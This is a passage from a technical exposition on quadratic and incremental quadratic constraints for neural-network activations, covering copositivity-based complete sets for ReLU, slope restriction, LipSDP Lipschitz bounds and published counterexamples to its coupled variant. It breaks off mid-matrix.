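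Each neuron's output must also depend only on its own input. Each constraint applies to one input vector at a time, so it cannot rule out a function that switches between the two versions from one input vector to another. For instance, the function that applies ReLU to every entry when the input vector has norm less than 1, and min(0, v) to every entry otherwise, satisfies every constraint in the complete set. An activation that acts neuron by neuron cannot switch this way, because one neuron's behaviour would have to change with another neuron's input.

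The constant entry 1 rules out all these other functions because it makes w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v available as constraints. At v = −1, the flipped version and the identity both output −1, which violates w ≥ 0. At v = 1, the zero function violates w ≥ v. To extend the complete set to this case, one appends the 1 to the vector u and requires the enlarged matrix, of size n + 1, to be copositive for each sign pattern.

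### What completeness costs

The complete set is hard to compute with because the number of sign patterns doubles with every neuron, from 16 for four neurons to 1,024 for ten and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is also co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues use a standard sufficient test for copositivity: a matrix is copositive if it is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. A semidefinite program can search for such a sum. The test identifies every copositive matrix up to size 4 but misses some at every larger size.

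They try the complete set on a recurrent network, one that feeds its own state back at every time step. The example has four state variables and four ReLUs, and a factor α scales the effect of the ReLUs on the rest of the system. The aim is to bound the gain, the largest possible ratio between the size of the output and the size of an outside disturbance, where size means the square root of the sum of squares over time. The proof looks for a matrix P, a constraint matrix M and a number γ such that, at every step,

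V(next state) − V(state) + e² − γ²d² + (the value of M at v, w) ≤ 0,

with d for the disturbance, e for the output and V(x) = xᵀPx. The last term is nonnegative for ReLU, so the inequality remains true without it. Adding up over all time steps, starting from the zero state, then shows that the gain is at most γ. A strict version of the inequality also proves that the state returns to zero when there is no disturbance.

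At α = 0 the ReLUs have no influence and the gain is 39.8. Vahedi Noori and colleagues computed bounds for 20 values of α between 0 and 0.6, using either the complete set or the smaller family of complementarity and copositive constraints on the 2n nonnegative numbers. Both curves start at 39.8, and the complete set gives the lower one. From α = 0.699 on, the smaller family no longer proves stability, while the complete set does so up to about α = 1.1016. Computing all 20 bounds took 17.5 seconds with the smaller family and 22.1 seconds with the complete set. Vahedi Noori and colleagues do not report the α at which the network becomes unstable, so the remaining conservatism is unknown.

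The gap in this example comes from the copositivity test, although Vahedi Noori and colleagues take it as a sign that the smaller family lacks some constraints. Suppose that M is strictly positive at every nonzero input-output pair of the ReLU layer, and write its quadratic expression in the numbers wᵢ and wᵢ − vᵢ. When these numbers are nonnegative and not all zero, the expression is positive wherever all the products wᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ) are zero. Add a large multiple of the sum of these products, which complementarity permits because the sum is zero on the graph. The new expression is positive for all nonnegative numbers except at zero, because the original expression is still positive where the products are small and the added term outweighs it elsewhere. So M belongs to the smaller family. The stability proof uses strict inequalities, so any M that satisfies them can be changed slightly to make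 it strictly positive. With a perfect copositivity test, both families would therefore give the same bounds.

They differ in practice because, for four neurons, the smaller family requires one copositive matrix of size 8, where the copositivity test is inexact, while the complete set requires sixteen of size 4, where it is exact. The complete set therefore allows a better test but requires 2ⁿ conditions for n neurons, and beyond four neurons its test is also inexact.

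### Blocks of neurons

Applying either family to all the neurons of a realistic network takes too much computation, so Khalife and colleagues divide the neurons into blocks and apply the smaller family within each block, with the same copositivity test. A block may span several layers. It can consist of consecutive neurons, or of neurons in the same layer whose incoming weights point in similar directions. No constraints link different blocks, so the block size sets the trade-off between accuracy and computation time. Neurons whose sign is the same for all permitted inputs need no ReLU constraints, so the method removes them beforehand.

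They tested blocks of up to ten neurons on ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The task was to bound each network's five outputs over a given set of inputs. Using the exact conditions for each neuron separately gave an average interval of width 182.2 for the first output. Adding the block constraints reduced this to 128.2, and the intervals for the other four outputs also shrank by 28 to 30 per cent. Both runs used the same bounds on the pre-activations, so the improvement comes from the block constraints. α-CROWN, a tool that propagates linear bounds through the network, gave a width of 373.3 for the first output.

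The improvement came with an increase in average solver time per bound from 8.3 to 239 seconds. Each network needs ten bounds, an upper and a lower one for each output, so solving them one after another takes about 40 minutes, against an average of 3.1 seconds per network for α-CROWN. Khalife and colleagues left the block constraints out when they computed bounds for the hidden layers, because each additional bound requires its own semidefinite program and the gain was typically too small to justify the time.

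## Slope restriction and incremental quadratic constraints

A sector bound limits each output by comparing it with its own input, and the ReLU conditions also apply to one evaluation at a time. Limiting how fast an output changes requires a condition on two evaluations. A function φ is slope-restricted on [α, β] if every chord of its graph, the straight line joining two of its points, has a slope between α and β. For any two different inputs v and ṽ, with outputs w and w̃, this means

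α ≤ (w̃ − w)/(ṽ − v) ≤ β.

By the mean value theorem, every chord slope of a differentiable function equals its derivative at some point in between, so the smallest and largest derivatives can serve as α and β. ReLU and tanh are slope-restricted on [0, 1]. The sigmoid, which lies in no sector through the origin, has derivative w(1 − w) and is slope-restricted on [0, ¼].

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gives the sigmoid the slope interval [0, 1]. This interval is valid but four times too wide, which makes the paper's bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer four times larger than necessary. The paper also states that every activation function used in deep learning satisfies the condition with α ≥ 0, but GELU and SiLU need a negative α.

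### The inequality on differences

Write Δv = ṽ − v and Δw = w̃ − w, and let s = Δw/Δv be the slope of the chord. Then s lies between α and β exactly when (s − α)(β − s) ≥ 0. Multiplying by the positive number (Δv)² gives

(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0.

This is the sector inequality with differences in place of values, and the doubled matrix is the same as before:

```
            [ -2αβ   α+β ] [ Δv ]
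[ Δv  Δw ]  [  α+β   -2  ] [ Δw ]   ≥   0
```

The outputs of tanh at 1 and 2 are 0.762 and 0.964, so Δv = 1, Δw ≈ 0.202 and Δw(Δv − Δw) ≈ 0.202 × 0.798 ≈ 0.161. If Δv = 0, the inequality Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 becomes −(Δw)² ≥ 0, which forces Δw = 0. Equal inputs therefore give equal outputs, whereas a sector bound allows the activation to change between evaluations.

### A sector around every point

Slope restriction places the graph in a sector around each of its points. To prove this, fix an input v* and move the point (v*, φ(v*)) to the origin by defining

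ψ(δ) = φ(v* + δ) − φ(v*).

Then ψ(0) = 0, and every chord of ψ is a shifted chord of φ with the same slope. The chord of ψ from 0 to δ has slope ψ(δ)/δ, so this ratio lies between α and β, which means that ψ lies in the sector [α, β]. Conversely, if φ satisfies this sector condition around every point, it is slope-restricted, because every chord starts at some point of the graph.

Each of these sectors adds information. For tanh at v = 2, the sector at the origin allows any output from 0 to 2, while the sector around the point (1, 0.762) allows only outputs from 0.762 to 1.762.

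A sector bound at the origin, in contrast, restricts only chords with one end at the origin. The oscillating function from the section on sector bounds can therefore lie in the sector [0, 1] and still have chords of unlimited slope.

### A whole layer, and the general definition

The inequalities of a layer's neurons add up as they do for sectors, each with its own multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ, and Δv and Δw now vectors, the sum is

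```
            [ -2αβΛ    (α+β)Λ ] [ Δv ]
[ Δv  Δw ]  [ (α+β)Λ    -2Λ   ] [ Δw ]   ≥   0
```

If the neurons have different slope bounds, diagonal matrices replace α and β, as in the version that Hashemi and colleagues use.

More generally, a function φ satisfies the incremental quadratic constraint defined by a symmetric matrix Q if

```
            [ Δv ]
[ Δv  Δw ] Q [ Δw ]   ≥   0
```

for every pair of inputs. Xu, Açıkmeşe and Corless (2018), in *Observer-Based Controllers for Incrementally Quadratic Nonlinear Systems with Disturbances*, list common properties that fit this definition. Two of them are a Lipschitz constant of at most γ and, for a scalar function, being nondecreasing:

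```
[ γ²I   0 ]          [ 0   I ]
[  0   -I ]          [ I   0 ]
```

The definition comes from work on observers, which are programs that estimate a machine's internal state from measurements. An observer runs a copy of the machine's equations and corrects it whenever its predicted measurements differ from the real ones. The estimation error then depends on the difference between a nonlinear function's value at the true state and its value near the estimated state. In *Observers for Systems with Nonlinearities Satisfying an Incremental Quadratic Inequality* (American Control Conference, 2005), Açıkmeşe and Corless described such functions by sets of matrices Q and so unified several earlier observer designs, including those for Lipschitz functions and for functions in sectors.

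One example is an underwater vehicle whose thrust and drag are proportional to w = v|v|, where v is the speed of the propeller or the vehicle. The slope of this function is 2|v|, which has no upper limit, so there is no finite slope bound β. But the function never decreases, so ΔvΔw ≥ 0 still holds, and this inequality was enough to design an observer. In simulation, the observer recovered both speeds from position measurements in under half a second.

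The 2005 paper cites L. P. D'Alto's 2004 Purdue University master's thesis, *Incremental quadratic stability*, for a lemma that turns bounds on a function's derivative into a statement about differences. D'Alto and Corless published an article with the same title in 2013. Fazlyab and colleagues and Hashemi and colleagues credit their definitions to a 2011 journal article by Açıkmeşe and Corless.

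### Gradients of convex functions

Fazlyab and colleagues derive their constraints by treating activations as gradients of convex functions. ReLU is the derivative of ½max(0, v)², tanh of log cosh v, and the sigmoid of log(1 + eᵛ). For one neuron, this restates the slope condition, because the derivative φ of a function Ψ has slopes between α and β exactly when Ψ curves upward at least as much as αv²/2 and at most as much as βv²/2. In optimisation, such a Ψ is called α-strongly convex and β-smooth.

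The gradient view is more useful when each output depends on several inputs, as in softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities:

wᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(vₙ)).

Softmax is the gradient of the convex function log(exp(v₁) + … + exp(vₙ)). For a smooth function of this kind, Δw = HΔv, where H is the average of the second-derivative matrix along the segment between the two inputs. H is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie in [α, β]. Therefore

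(Δw − αΔv)ᵀ(βΔv − Δw) = Δvᵀ(H − αI)(βI − H)Δv ≥ 0,

because the two matrices in the middle commute and neither has a negative eigenvalue.

The inequality Δwᵀ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 can fail if H is not symmetric. The rotation that maps (v₁, v₂) to (−v₂, v₁) has Lipschitz constant 1 and satisfies ΔvᵀΔw = 0, so it meets the vector versions of both slope limits. But it gives Δwᵀ(Δv − Δw) = −|Δv|², which is negative whenever Δv ≠ 0. Its Jacobian is not symmetric, so it is not the gradient of any function.

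Fazlyab and colleagues use α = 0 and β = 1 for softmax, but β = ½ is also valid because the eigenvalues of the softmax Jacobian H never exceed ½. Unlike a layer of ReLUs, softmax does not allow a separate multiplier for each entry, because the inequality can fail for a single entry. For example, when the scores change from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the probabilities change from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.881, 0.119). The second entry has Δv₂ = 0 and Δw₂ ≈ −0.381, which violates its inequality. With β = 1, the left-hand sides for the two entries sum to about 0.47, so the summed inequality holds.

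### Comparing two runs of a network

Robustness concerns two runs of the same network, one on the original input and one on a changed input. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, the distance between the two outputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs.

Fazlyab and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a classifier that picks the class with the highest score. If the output vector moves by a distance d, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·d, because that difference is the inner product of the output with a vector of length √2, whose only nonzero entries are 1 and −1. A margin m between the highest and second-highest scores therefore keeps the label unchanged for every input change shorter than m/(√2·L). With a margin of 2 and L = 4, the safe distance is about 0.354. Doubling the bound on L halves the distance that can be guaranteed.

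The certificates in the first section require solving a new semidefinite program for each image. A Lipschitz bound L requires solving only one for the network, and the guarantee for any image can then be computed from L and the image's scores. However, L must be large enough for the steepest part of the network, even when the image lies in a flat region.

Pairs also arise when a network controls a machine. Hashemi and colleagues consider a machine with state x whose next state is Ax + Bf(x), where f is the network. Let x* be an equilibrium, a state that the machine never leaves once it is there. The next state's deviation from x* is

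A(x − x*) + B(f(x) − f(x*)),

so a proof that a quadratic measure of the deviation shrinks at every step is an incremental quadratic constraint on f. One member of the pair is always x*.

For a network with one hidden layer, the biases cancel in the differences, which leaves

Δv = W₀Δx and Δf = W₁Δw.

### The Lipschitz inequality for one hidden layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *LipKernel*). Fazlyab and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound with a method called LipSDP. For one hidden layer, the derivation takes three steps.

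Substituting Δv = W₀Δx into the layer constraint gives an inequality in Δx and Δw:

```
            [ -2αβW₀ᵀΛW₀    (α+β)W₀ᵀΛ ] [ Δx ]
[ Δx  Δw ]  [ (α+β)ΛW₀        -2Λ     ] [ Δw ]   ≥   0
```

The property to prove is |Δf|² ≤ ρ|Δx|², where ρ stands for L². In the same variables, it reads ρ|Δx|² − |W₁Δw|² ≥ 0.

The S-procedure then asks that the property's left-hand side minus the constraint's left-hand side be nonnegative for all Δx and Δw, whether or not a network can produce them. With the signs reversed, this means that the matrix

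```
[ -2αβW₀ᵀΛW₀ - ρI      (α+β)W₀ᵀΛ     ]
[ (α+β)ΛW₀             -2Λ + W₁ᵀW₁   ]
```

must have no positive eigenvalue. Its entries are linear in ρ and Λ, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program, and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The program has one multiplier per neuron. For deeper networks, the vector holds the differences at every layer, and each layer contributes its own constraint.

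Take one ReLU neuron with unit weights, f(x) = max(0, x). Here α = 0, β = 1 and W₀ = W₁ = 1, and the matrix is

```
[ -ρ     λ    ]
[  λ   1 - 2λ ]
```

It has no positive eigenvalue when λ > ½ and ρ(2λ − 1) ≥ λ². (At λ = ½ the second condition fails.) The smallest ρ for a given λ is therefore

λ²/(2λ − 1) = 1 + (λ − 1)²/(2λ − 1),

which is smallest at λ = 1, where ρ = 1. The bound on the Lipschitz constant is 1, which is exact because ReLU has slope 1 at positive inputs. A poor multiplier gives a valid but weaker bound: with λ = 2, ρ is 4/3 and the bound is about 1.155. The proof at λ = 1 is the identity

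(Δx)² − (Δw)² = 2Δw(Δx − Δw) + (Δx − Δw)².

The same inequality can also be enforced during training. In *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) reverse its sign and rewrite it as a condition that a larger matrix be positive definite. They subtract a multiple of the matrix's log-determinant from the training loss, so the loss grows without limit as the matrix approaches the edge of the permitted set. The condition is not jointly convex in the weights and multipliers because the matrix contains the product ΛW₀. *LipKernel* avoids the log-determinant term by computing each layer's weights from free parameters with a formula that always satisfies the inequalities.

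### How tight the bound is

A simpler upper bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. For slopes in [0, 1], LipSDP is never worse than this. Set every multiplier to c = ‖W₁‖² and let ρ = c‖W₀‖². The expression that must be nonnegative then equals

(ρ|Δx|² − c|Δv|²) + c|Δv − Δw|² + (c|Δw|² − |W₁Δw|²),

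and each of the three terms is nonnegative.

Three networks, each with two ReLU neurons and weights of ±1, show when it is better. In each network both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2.

| Network | Equal to | True Lipschitz constant | Largest constant for any biases | LipSDP bound | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | \|x\| | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
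| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | x | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the first network, the certificate with both multipliers equal to 1 is exact. It relies on ReLU never decreasing. If we knew only that ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, the two neurons could have slopes of 1 and −1, and the bound would be 2.

In the other two rows, the bound is loose for the network shown but tight over all networks with the same weights. Changing only the biases turns the second network into ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has slope 1 between 0 and 1, and the third into ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals 2x between −1 and 1. The biases cancel in the differences between pre-activations at two inputs, so one bound has to cover all of these networks. The same is true for any layer of ReLUs, because the pre-activations at x = 0 equal the biases, and suitable biases can therefore turn on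 any chosen set of neurons. No method that uses only the weights can give a valid bound below the steepest slope that such a choice produces.

Fazlyab and colleagues compare their bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, ‖W₁W₀‖ for one hidden layer, which they call a lower bound on the true constant. It is a valid lower bound if some region of inputs makes every ReLU active, but such a region need not exist. For the third network the norm is 2, although the true constant is 1. However, the identity activation has slope 1, so any certificate based only on slopes in [0, 1] must give at least this norm. When a LipSDP bound comes close to it, as Fazlyab and colleagues report for networks trained on images of handwritten digits, the method has almost reached the limit of what slopes alone can prove, though the true constant may still be lower.

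In the same experiments, on networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP with diagonal multipliers gave tighter bounds than two competing methods. Its running time rose steeply with the number of neurons, from 5.2 seconds for 500 neurons to 735 seconds for 3,000 in networks with one hidden layer, on a nine-core processor. The largest test had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Fazlyab and colleagues kept its running time to about 12 minutes by splitting the network into groups of five layers and multiplying the groups' bounds, which usually loosens the result.

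### What differencing does to the ReLU conditions

Of the three conditions that describe ReLU exactly, the two linear ones, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v, have no counterpart for differences. If aΔv + bΔw ≥ 0 held for all pairs of inputs, swapping the inputs would reverse the signs of Δv and Δw, so the expression would have to be zero for every pair. Two positive inputs have Δw = Δv and two negative inputs have Δw = 0, so a and b must both be zero. For example, w is never negative, but Δw is negative whenever the output falls.

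Complementarity, w(v − w) = 0, survives only as an inequality. The expansion that split the slope constraint between two neurons into products applies equally to two runs of one neuron, and complementarity in each run reduces it to

Δw(Δv − Δw) = w̃(w − v) + w(w̃ − ṽ).

Both terms on the right are products of nonnegative numbers. They are zero when the two pre-activations have the same sign, but not when the signs differ. For v = −1 and ṽ = 2, the outputs are 0 and 2, so Δv = 3, Δw = 2 and the left-hand side is 2. The multiplier λ, which could take either sign in the pointwise description, must therefore be nonnegative here.

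A single ReLU neuron attains every pair (Δv, Δw) that the slope constraint allows. For example, when Δv = 3, the inputs t − 3 and t give Δw = t for any t between 0 and 3. By the S-lemma, every other valid quadratic constraint on Δv and Δw is a nonnegative multiple of the slope constraint plus a quadratic form that is never negative. Any further information about the neuron has to come from v and w themselves, such as knowing that v is positive in both runs.

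For tanh, the slope constraint allows larger output differences than the function can produce. When Δv = 3, Δw is at most 2·tanh(1.5) ≈ 1.81, reached at the inputs −1.5 and 1.5, but the constraint allows values up to 3.

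## Two inputs or two neurons: which pairs a constraint may compare

Slope restriction limits the slope of the chord between any two points on an activation function's graph. In the Lipschitz certificates above, both points came from one neuron at two network inputs. They can also come from two neurons at one input, provided both neurons apply the same function. The inequalities for these two cases look almost identical, and the 2019 paper that introduced LipSDP confused them. As a result, one variant of the method certifies a Lipschitz constant of zero for a network whose output varies.

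That network is f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5. At the inputs 0 and 1, its two neurons produce four points (v, w) on the graph of tanh:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | (1, 0.762) | (−1, −0.762) |
| x = 1 | (2, 0.964) | (0, 0) |

Any two of these points span a chord, so there are six chords:

| End points of the chord | Slope |
|---|---|
| Neuron 1 at both inputs | 0.202 |
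| Neuron 2 at both inputs | 0.762 |
| Both neurons at x = 0 | 0.762 |
| Both neurons at x = 1 | 0.482 |
| Neuron 1 at x = 0, neuron 2 at x = 1 | 0.762 |
| Neuron 2 at x = 0, neuron 1 at x = 1 | 0.575 |

All six slopes lie between 0 and 1. If one neuron used tanh and the other ReLU, slope restriction would cover only the top two rows, because the other chords would join points on different graphs.

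The table has no row that compares the change in neuron 1 with the change in neuron 2. Those changes are (Δv, Δw) = (1, 0.202) and (1, 0.762). The first is not a point on the graph of tanh, and the line through the two points is vertical, so slope restriction cannot apply to this pair.

### Two neurons at one input

For two neurons that share an activation function with slopes in [α, β], the chord between their points gives

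(w₁ − w₂ − α(v₁ − v₂))(β(v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0.

This constraint is written in terms of differences, but it is pointwise because it involves only one evaluation of the network. It forces w₁ = w₂ when v₁ = v₂, as in the earlier example of two tanh neurons with the same input, where the sector bound allowed any network output between −|x| and |x|.

In the network above, v₁ − v₂ = 2 at every input. The constraint becomes (w₁ − w₂)(2 − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0, so w₁ − w₂ lies between 0 and 2 and f lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The true output peaks at 1.023 and approaches −0.5 far from the origin, so the lower bound is exact. Sector bounds alone would allow w₁ − w₂ to reach 11 at x = 10.

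In their safety-verification paper, Fazlyab and colleagues give each pair of neurons its own multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and add up the inequalities:

```
          [ -2αβT   (α+β)T ] [ v ]
[ v  w ]  [ (α+β)T    -2T  ] [ w ]   ≥   0
```

For a single pair with multiplier 1, the matrix T is

```
[  1  -1 ]
[ -1   1 ]
```

and in general T is the sum of such blocks, each placed in the rows and columns of its two neurons. The neurons may belong to different layers, which is why Fazlyab and colleagues expect the largest benefit in deep networks. The number of pairs grows quickly, though, from 4,950 for 100 neurons to about 4.5 million for 3,000.

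There are further valid constraints of this type. Suppose that φ(0) = 0 and the slopes lie in [0, 1], and let u = v − w. Adding sector and two-neuron constraints gives wᵀQu ≥ 0, where Q is symmetric, its off-diagonal entries are at most zero and its rows have nonnegative sums. In their paper on recurrent networks, Vahedi Noori and colleagues use a known result that Q need not be symmetric, as long as its columns also have nonnegative sums. With three neurons, for example,

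w₁(u₁ − u₂) + w₂(u₂ − u₃) + w₃(u₃ − u₁) ≥ 0.

This holds because neither w nor u decreases as v increases, so sorting the neurons by w also sorts them by u. The sum of products of two lists is largest when both lists are in the same order. No combination of the symmetric constraints yields this inequality.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues also pair neurons across time. They stack N consecutive steps of a recurrent network into one long layer, so a chord can join neuron 1 at one step to neuron 2 at another. These chords correspond to the bottom two rows of the table, and they are valid because every end point is an actual input-output pair.

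### The coupled Lipschitz certificate

The LipSDP paper contains three variants. One uses a separate multiplier for each neuron and another a single multiplier for each layer, so both have diagonal T. In the third, which Fazlyab and colleagues present as the most accurate, T may also contain the two-neuron blocks. They claim that

```
            [ -2αβT   (α+β)T ] [ Δv ]
[ Δv  Δw ]  [ (α+β)T    -2T  ] [ Δw ]   ≥   0
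```

holds for every such T, where Δv and Δw are differences between two runs. A year later, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, refuted the claim with two counterexamples.

One of them uses two ReLU neurons, whose pre-activations are (0, 1) in one run and (−1.5, 0) in the other. The outputs are (0, 1) and (0, 0), so Δv = (1.5, 1) and Δw = (0, 1). With T equal to the single block above, α = 0 and β = 1, the left-hand side is

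2(Δw₁ − Δw₂)(Δv₁ − Δv₂ − Δw₁ + Δw₂) = 2 · (−1) · (0.5 + 1) = −3.

Pauli and colleagues print −2, which is the value for pre-activations of (−1, 0) in the second run, so one of the printed numbers seems to be a mistake. Both values are negative, so either one disproves the claim. The pointwise constraint holds in both runs, with a left-hand side of zero.

The proof fails where it shifts the activation functions. Fazlyab and colleagues fix one run, replace each neuron's function with ψ(δ) = φ(v + δ) − φ(v), as in the construction of a sector around every point, and apply the two-neuron constraint to these shifted functions. That constraint requires both neurons to have the same function, but ψ depends on v, so neurons with different pre-activations have different shifted functions. In the ReLU example, shifting around the second run gives ReLU(δ − 1.5) and ReLU(δ). The point (1.5, 0) lies on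 the first graph and (1, 1) on the second, and the line through them has slope −2.

The other counterexample is the tanh network from the start of this section, which Pauli and colleagues write with both input weights equal to −1. They chose it because it follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2 with an error of at most 0.0843, and so they put its Lipschitz constant at about 1. The exact value follows from the derivative,

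f′(x) = tanh²(x − 1) − tanh²(x + 1),

whose largest absolute value is about 0.9335, near x = ±1.06.

The input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, −1) are those of the earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), so the bounds are also the same: 2 from the product of the norms and 1 from LipSDP with diagonal multipliers. With both multipliers and ρ equal to 1, the Lipschitz inequality for one hidden layer requires that the matrix

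```
[ -1   1   1 ]
[  1  -1  -1 ]
[  1  -1  -1 ]
```

have no positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0, so 1 is a proven upper bound. It exceeds 0.9335 because, as before, it has to cover every choice of biases.

Now let T be the two-neuron block. Both neurons have the same input weight, so T multiplied by the input weights is zero and the matrix becomes

```
[ -ρ   0   0 ]
[  0  -1   1 ]
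[  0   1  -1 ]
```

with eigenvalues −ρ, 0 and −2. It passes the test for every ρ > 0, however small, and this would prove that f is constant. In fact, f falls from 1.023 at x = 0 to 0.464 at x = 1. The false step is visible in the differences: both pre-activations change by Δx, so the coupled inequality reduces to −2(Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≥ 0, which would force the two outputs to change by the same amount.

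Fazlyab and colleagues could not have found the error by comparing their bounds with the norm of the product of the weight matrices, as they did for other variants. If the activation is the identity, then Δw = Δv and the coupled expression is zero, so a certificate with coupled multipliers never gives a bound below that norm, even if the bound is false. In the tanh network, the norm is 0 and the false bound is also 0. Bounds close to this norm, which they report for the coupled variant, are therefore not evidence of accuracy.

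The timings and comparisons reported earlier for diagonal multipliers are unaffected. Only one experiment plots coupled bounds, on a random network with 100 hidden neurons, and those bounds are not certified.

No other choice of coupling can repair the inequality in this matrix form, which is ΔwᵀT(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 for slopes in [0, 1]. If ReLU neuron i has a positive input in both runs, neuron j has a negative input in both runs and all other inputs are unchanged, the left-hand side is TᵢⱼΔvᵢΔvⱼ. Since Δvᵢ and Δvⱼ can have equal or opposite signs, Tᵢⱼ must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair of distinct neurons, so T must be diagonal.

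Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe the matrices Q above as a special case of Zames–Falb multipliers, which control engineers use to prove the stability of feedback loops. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025) cites a related article by Kulkarni and Safonov, "Incremental positivity nonpreservation by stability multipliers". In other words, a multiplier that keeps an inequality true for individual signals can make it false for differences between signals.

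Pauli and colleagues kept the diagonal certificate and used it to train networks. They alternated between ordinary gradient steps on the loss and a semidefinite program that reduced the Lipschitz bound. For a network with 50 hidden tanh neurons that classifies handwritten digits, the bound fell from 96.6 to 8.74 and accuracy fell from 96.65 to 96.45 per cent. A standard penalty on the size of the weights gave a similar bound, 9.49, but accuracy dropped to 90.58 per cent. Their training took 2,566 seconds instead of 56.

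### Every valid constraint between two runs

A constraint need not use a diagonal T if its matrix may take another form. In their paper on complete sets, Vahedi Noori and colleagues determine all incremental quadratic constraints that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. They treat two runs of n neurons as one run of a layer with 2n neurons and apply the complete set of pointwise constraints to that layer. This gives one copositivity condition for each combination of signs in the two runs, or 4ⁿ conditions on matrices of size 2n.

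With one neuron, the constraint is aΔv² + 2bΔvΔw + cΔw² ≥ 0, and the sign combinations give the following requirements:

- If the neuron is positive in both runs, then Δw = Δv, which requires a + 2b + c ≥ 0.
- If it is negative in both runs, then Δw = 0, which requires a ≥ 0.
- If its pre-activation is p ≥ 0 in one run and −q ≤ 0 in the other, then Δv = p + q and Δw = p. This requires (a + 2b + c)p² + 2(a + b)pq + aq² ≥ 0 for all nonnegative p and q. Swapping the runs leads to the same condition.

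The pointwise set requires only a + 2b + c ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0. The multiplier on Δw(Δv − Δw) must be nonnegative because of the mixed case.

For three neurons there are 64 conditions, and for ten there are more than a million. The standard sufficient test for copositivity is exact only for matrices up to size 4 × 4, which here corresponds to two neurons.

The constraints in the complete incremental set for ReLU also hold for any other activation whose slopes stay between 0 and 1, such as tanh. A ReLU neuron can produce any pair (Δv, Δw) with Δw = sΔv and s between 0 and 1, and each neuron in a layer can have its own s, chosen independently. The set therefore contains exactly the constraints that hold for all such choices. The complete pointwise set, by contrast, comes close to determining ReLU.

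This also means that one slope constraint per neuron already describes the possible differences exactly. The other constraints in the set follow from these, so they can help only by giving the S-procedure more inequalities to add up, which makes it less conservative. With a single neuron there is no gain, by the S-lemma. Vahedi Noori and colleagues first conjectured that the slope constraints made up the complete set, then found a network where the complete set gave a smaller Lipschitz bound.

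### Where the slope constraints lose

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons shows the loss. Let

v₁ = x₁,  v₂ = ½x₁ + (√3/2)x₂,  f = w₁ − w₂,

with any biases. The two weight vectors have length 1 and meet at an angle of 60 degrees. When only one neuron is on, the steepest slope of f is 1. When both are on, f changes at a rate given by the difference of the weight vectors, which also has length 1. The Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 1.

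LipSDP cannot prove this. By symmetry its two multipliers can be taken equal to a common value c, and the certificate then requires

ρ ≥ 3c/4 and ρ ≥ c²/(4(c − 1)).

The two limits meet at c = 3/2, where ρ = 9/8, and moving c in either direction raises one of them. The best bound is √(9/8) ≈ 1.061. The proof is the identity

(9/8)|Δx|² − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)² = 3Δw₁(Δv₁ − Δw₁) + 3Δw₂(Δv₂ − Δw₂) + (3/2)(Δw₁ + Δw₂ − ½(Δv₁ + Δv₂))² + ½(Δw₁ − Δw₂ − (3/2)(Δv₁ − Δv₂))².

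The complete set gives the exact value, because it contains the constraint

(4/3)(Δv₁² − Δv₁Δv₂ + Δv₂²) − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≥ 0.

The first term equals |Δx|², so this inequality is the property written in Δv and Δw. It holds because the left-hand side is concave in each neuron's slope s, so its minimum occurs where every slope is 0 or 1, and it is nonnegative in all four of those cases. With both slopes at 1 it equals (Δv₁ + Δv₂)²/3. With only the first at 1 it is (Δv₁ − 2Δv₂)²/3, with only the second at 1 it is (2Δv₁ − Δv₂)²/3, and with both at 0 it is |Δx|².

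The example also shows why completeness requires so much computation. Checking that this constraint belongs to the set means checking all 2ⁿ on-off patterns of the n neurons, which is the same work as finding the Lipschitz constant directly. For one hidden layer, however, the conditions are simpler than in the general theorem. The Lipschitz inequality forces the coefficient of each Δwᵢ² to be zero or negative, so the concavity argument always applies. This leaves 2ⁿ eigenvalue conditions on n × n matrices and no copositivity test.

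### A cheaper inequality for pairs of neurons

To avoid the exponential number of conditions, Vahedi Noori and colleagues extract one family from the complete set. It rests on an inequality for any two neurons in two runs:

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0.

The proof uses only the fact that each Δwᵢ lies between 0 and Δvᵢ. If Δv₁ and Δv₂ have the same sign, so do Δw₁ and Δw₂, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, then Δw₁Δw₂ is at least Δv₁Δv₂, because each output changes by no more than its input, so the left-hand side is at least (Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δv₁Δv₂ = Δv₁² + Δv₂².

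In the order (Δv₁, Δv₂, Δw₁, Δw₂), the matrix is

```
[  1  -1   0   0 ]
[ -1   1   0   0 ]
[  0   0   0   1 ]
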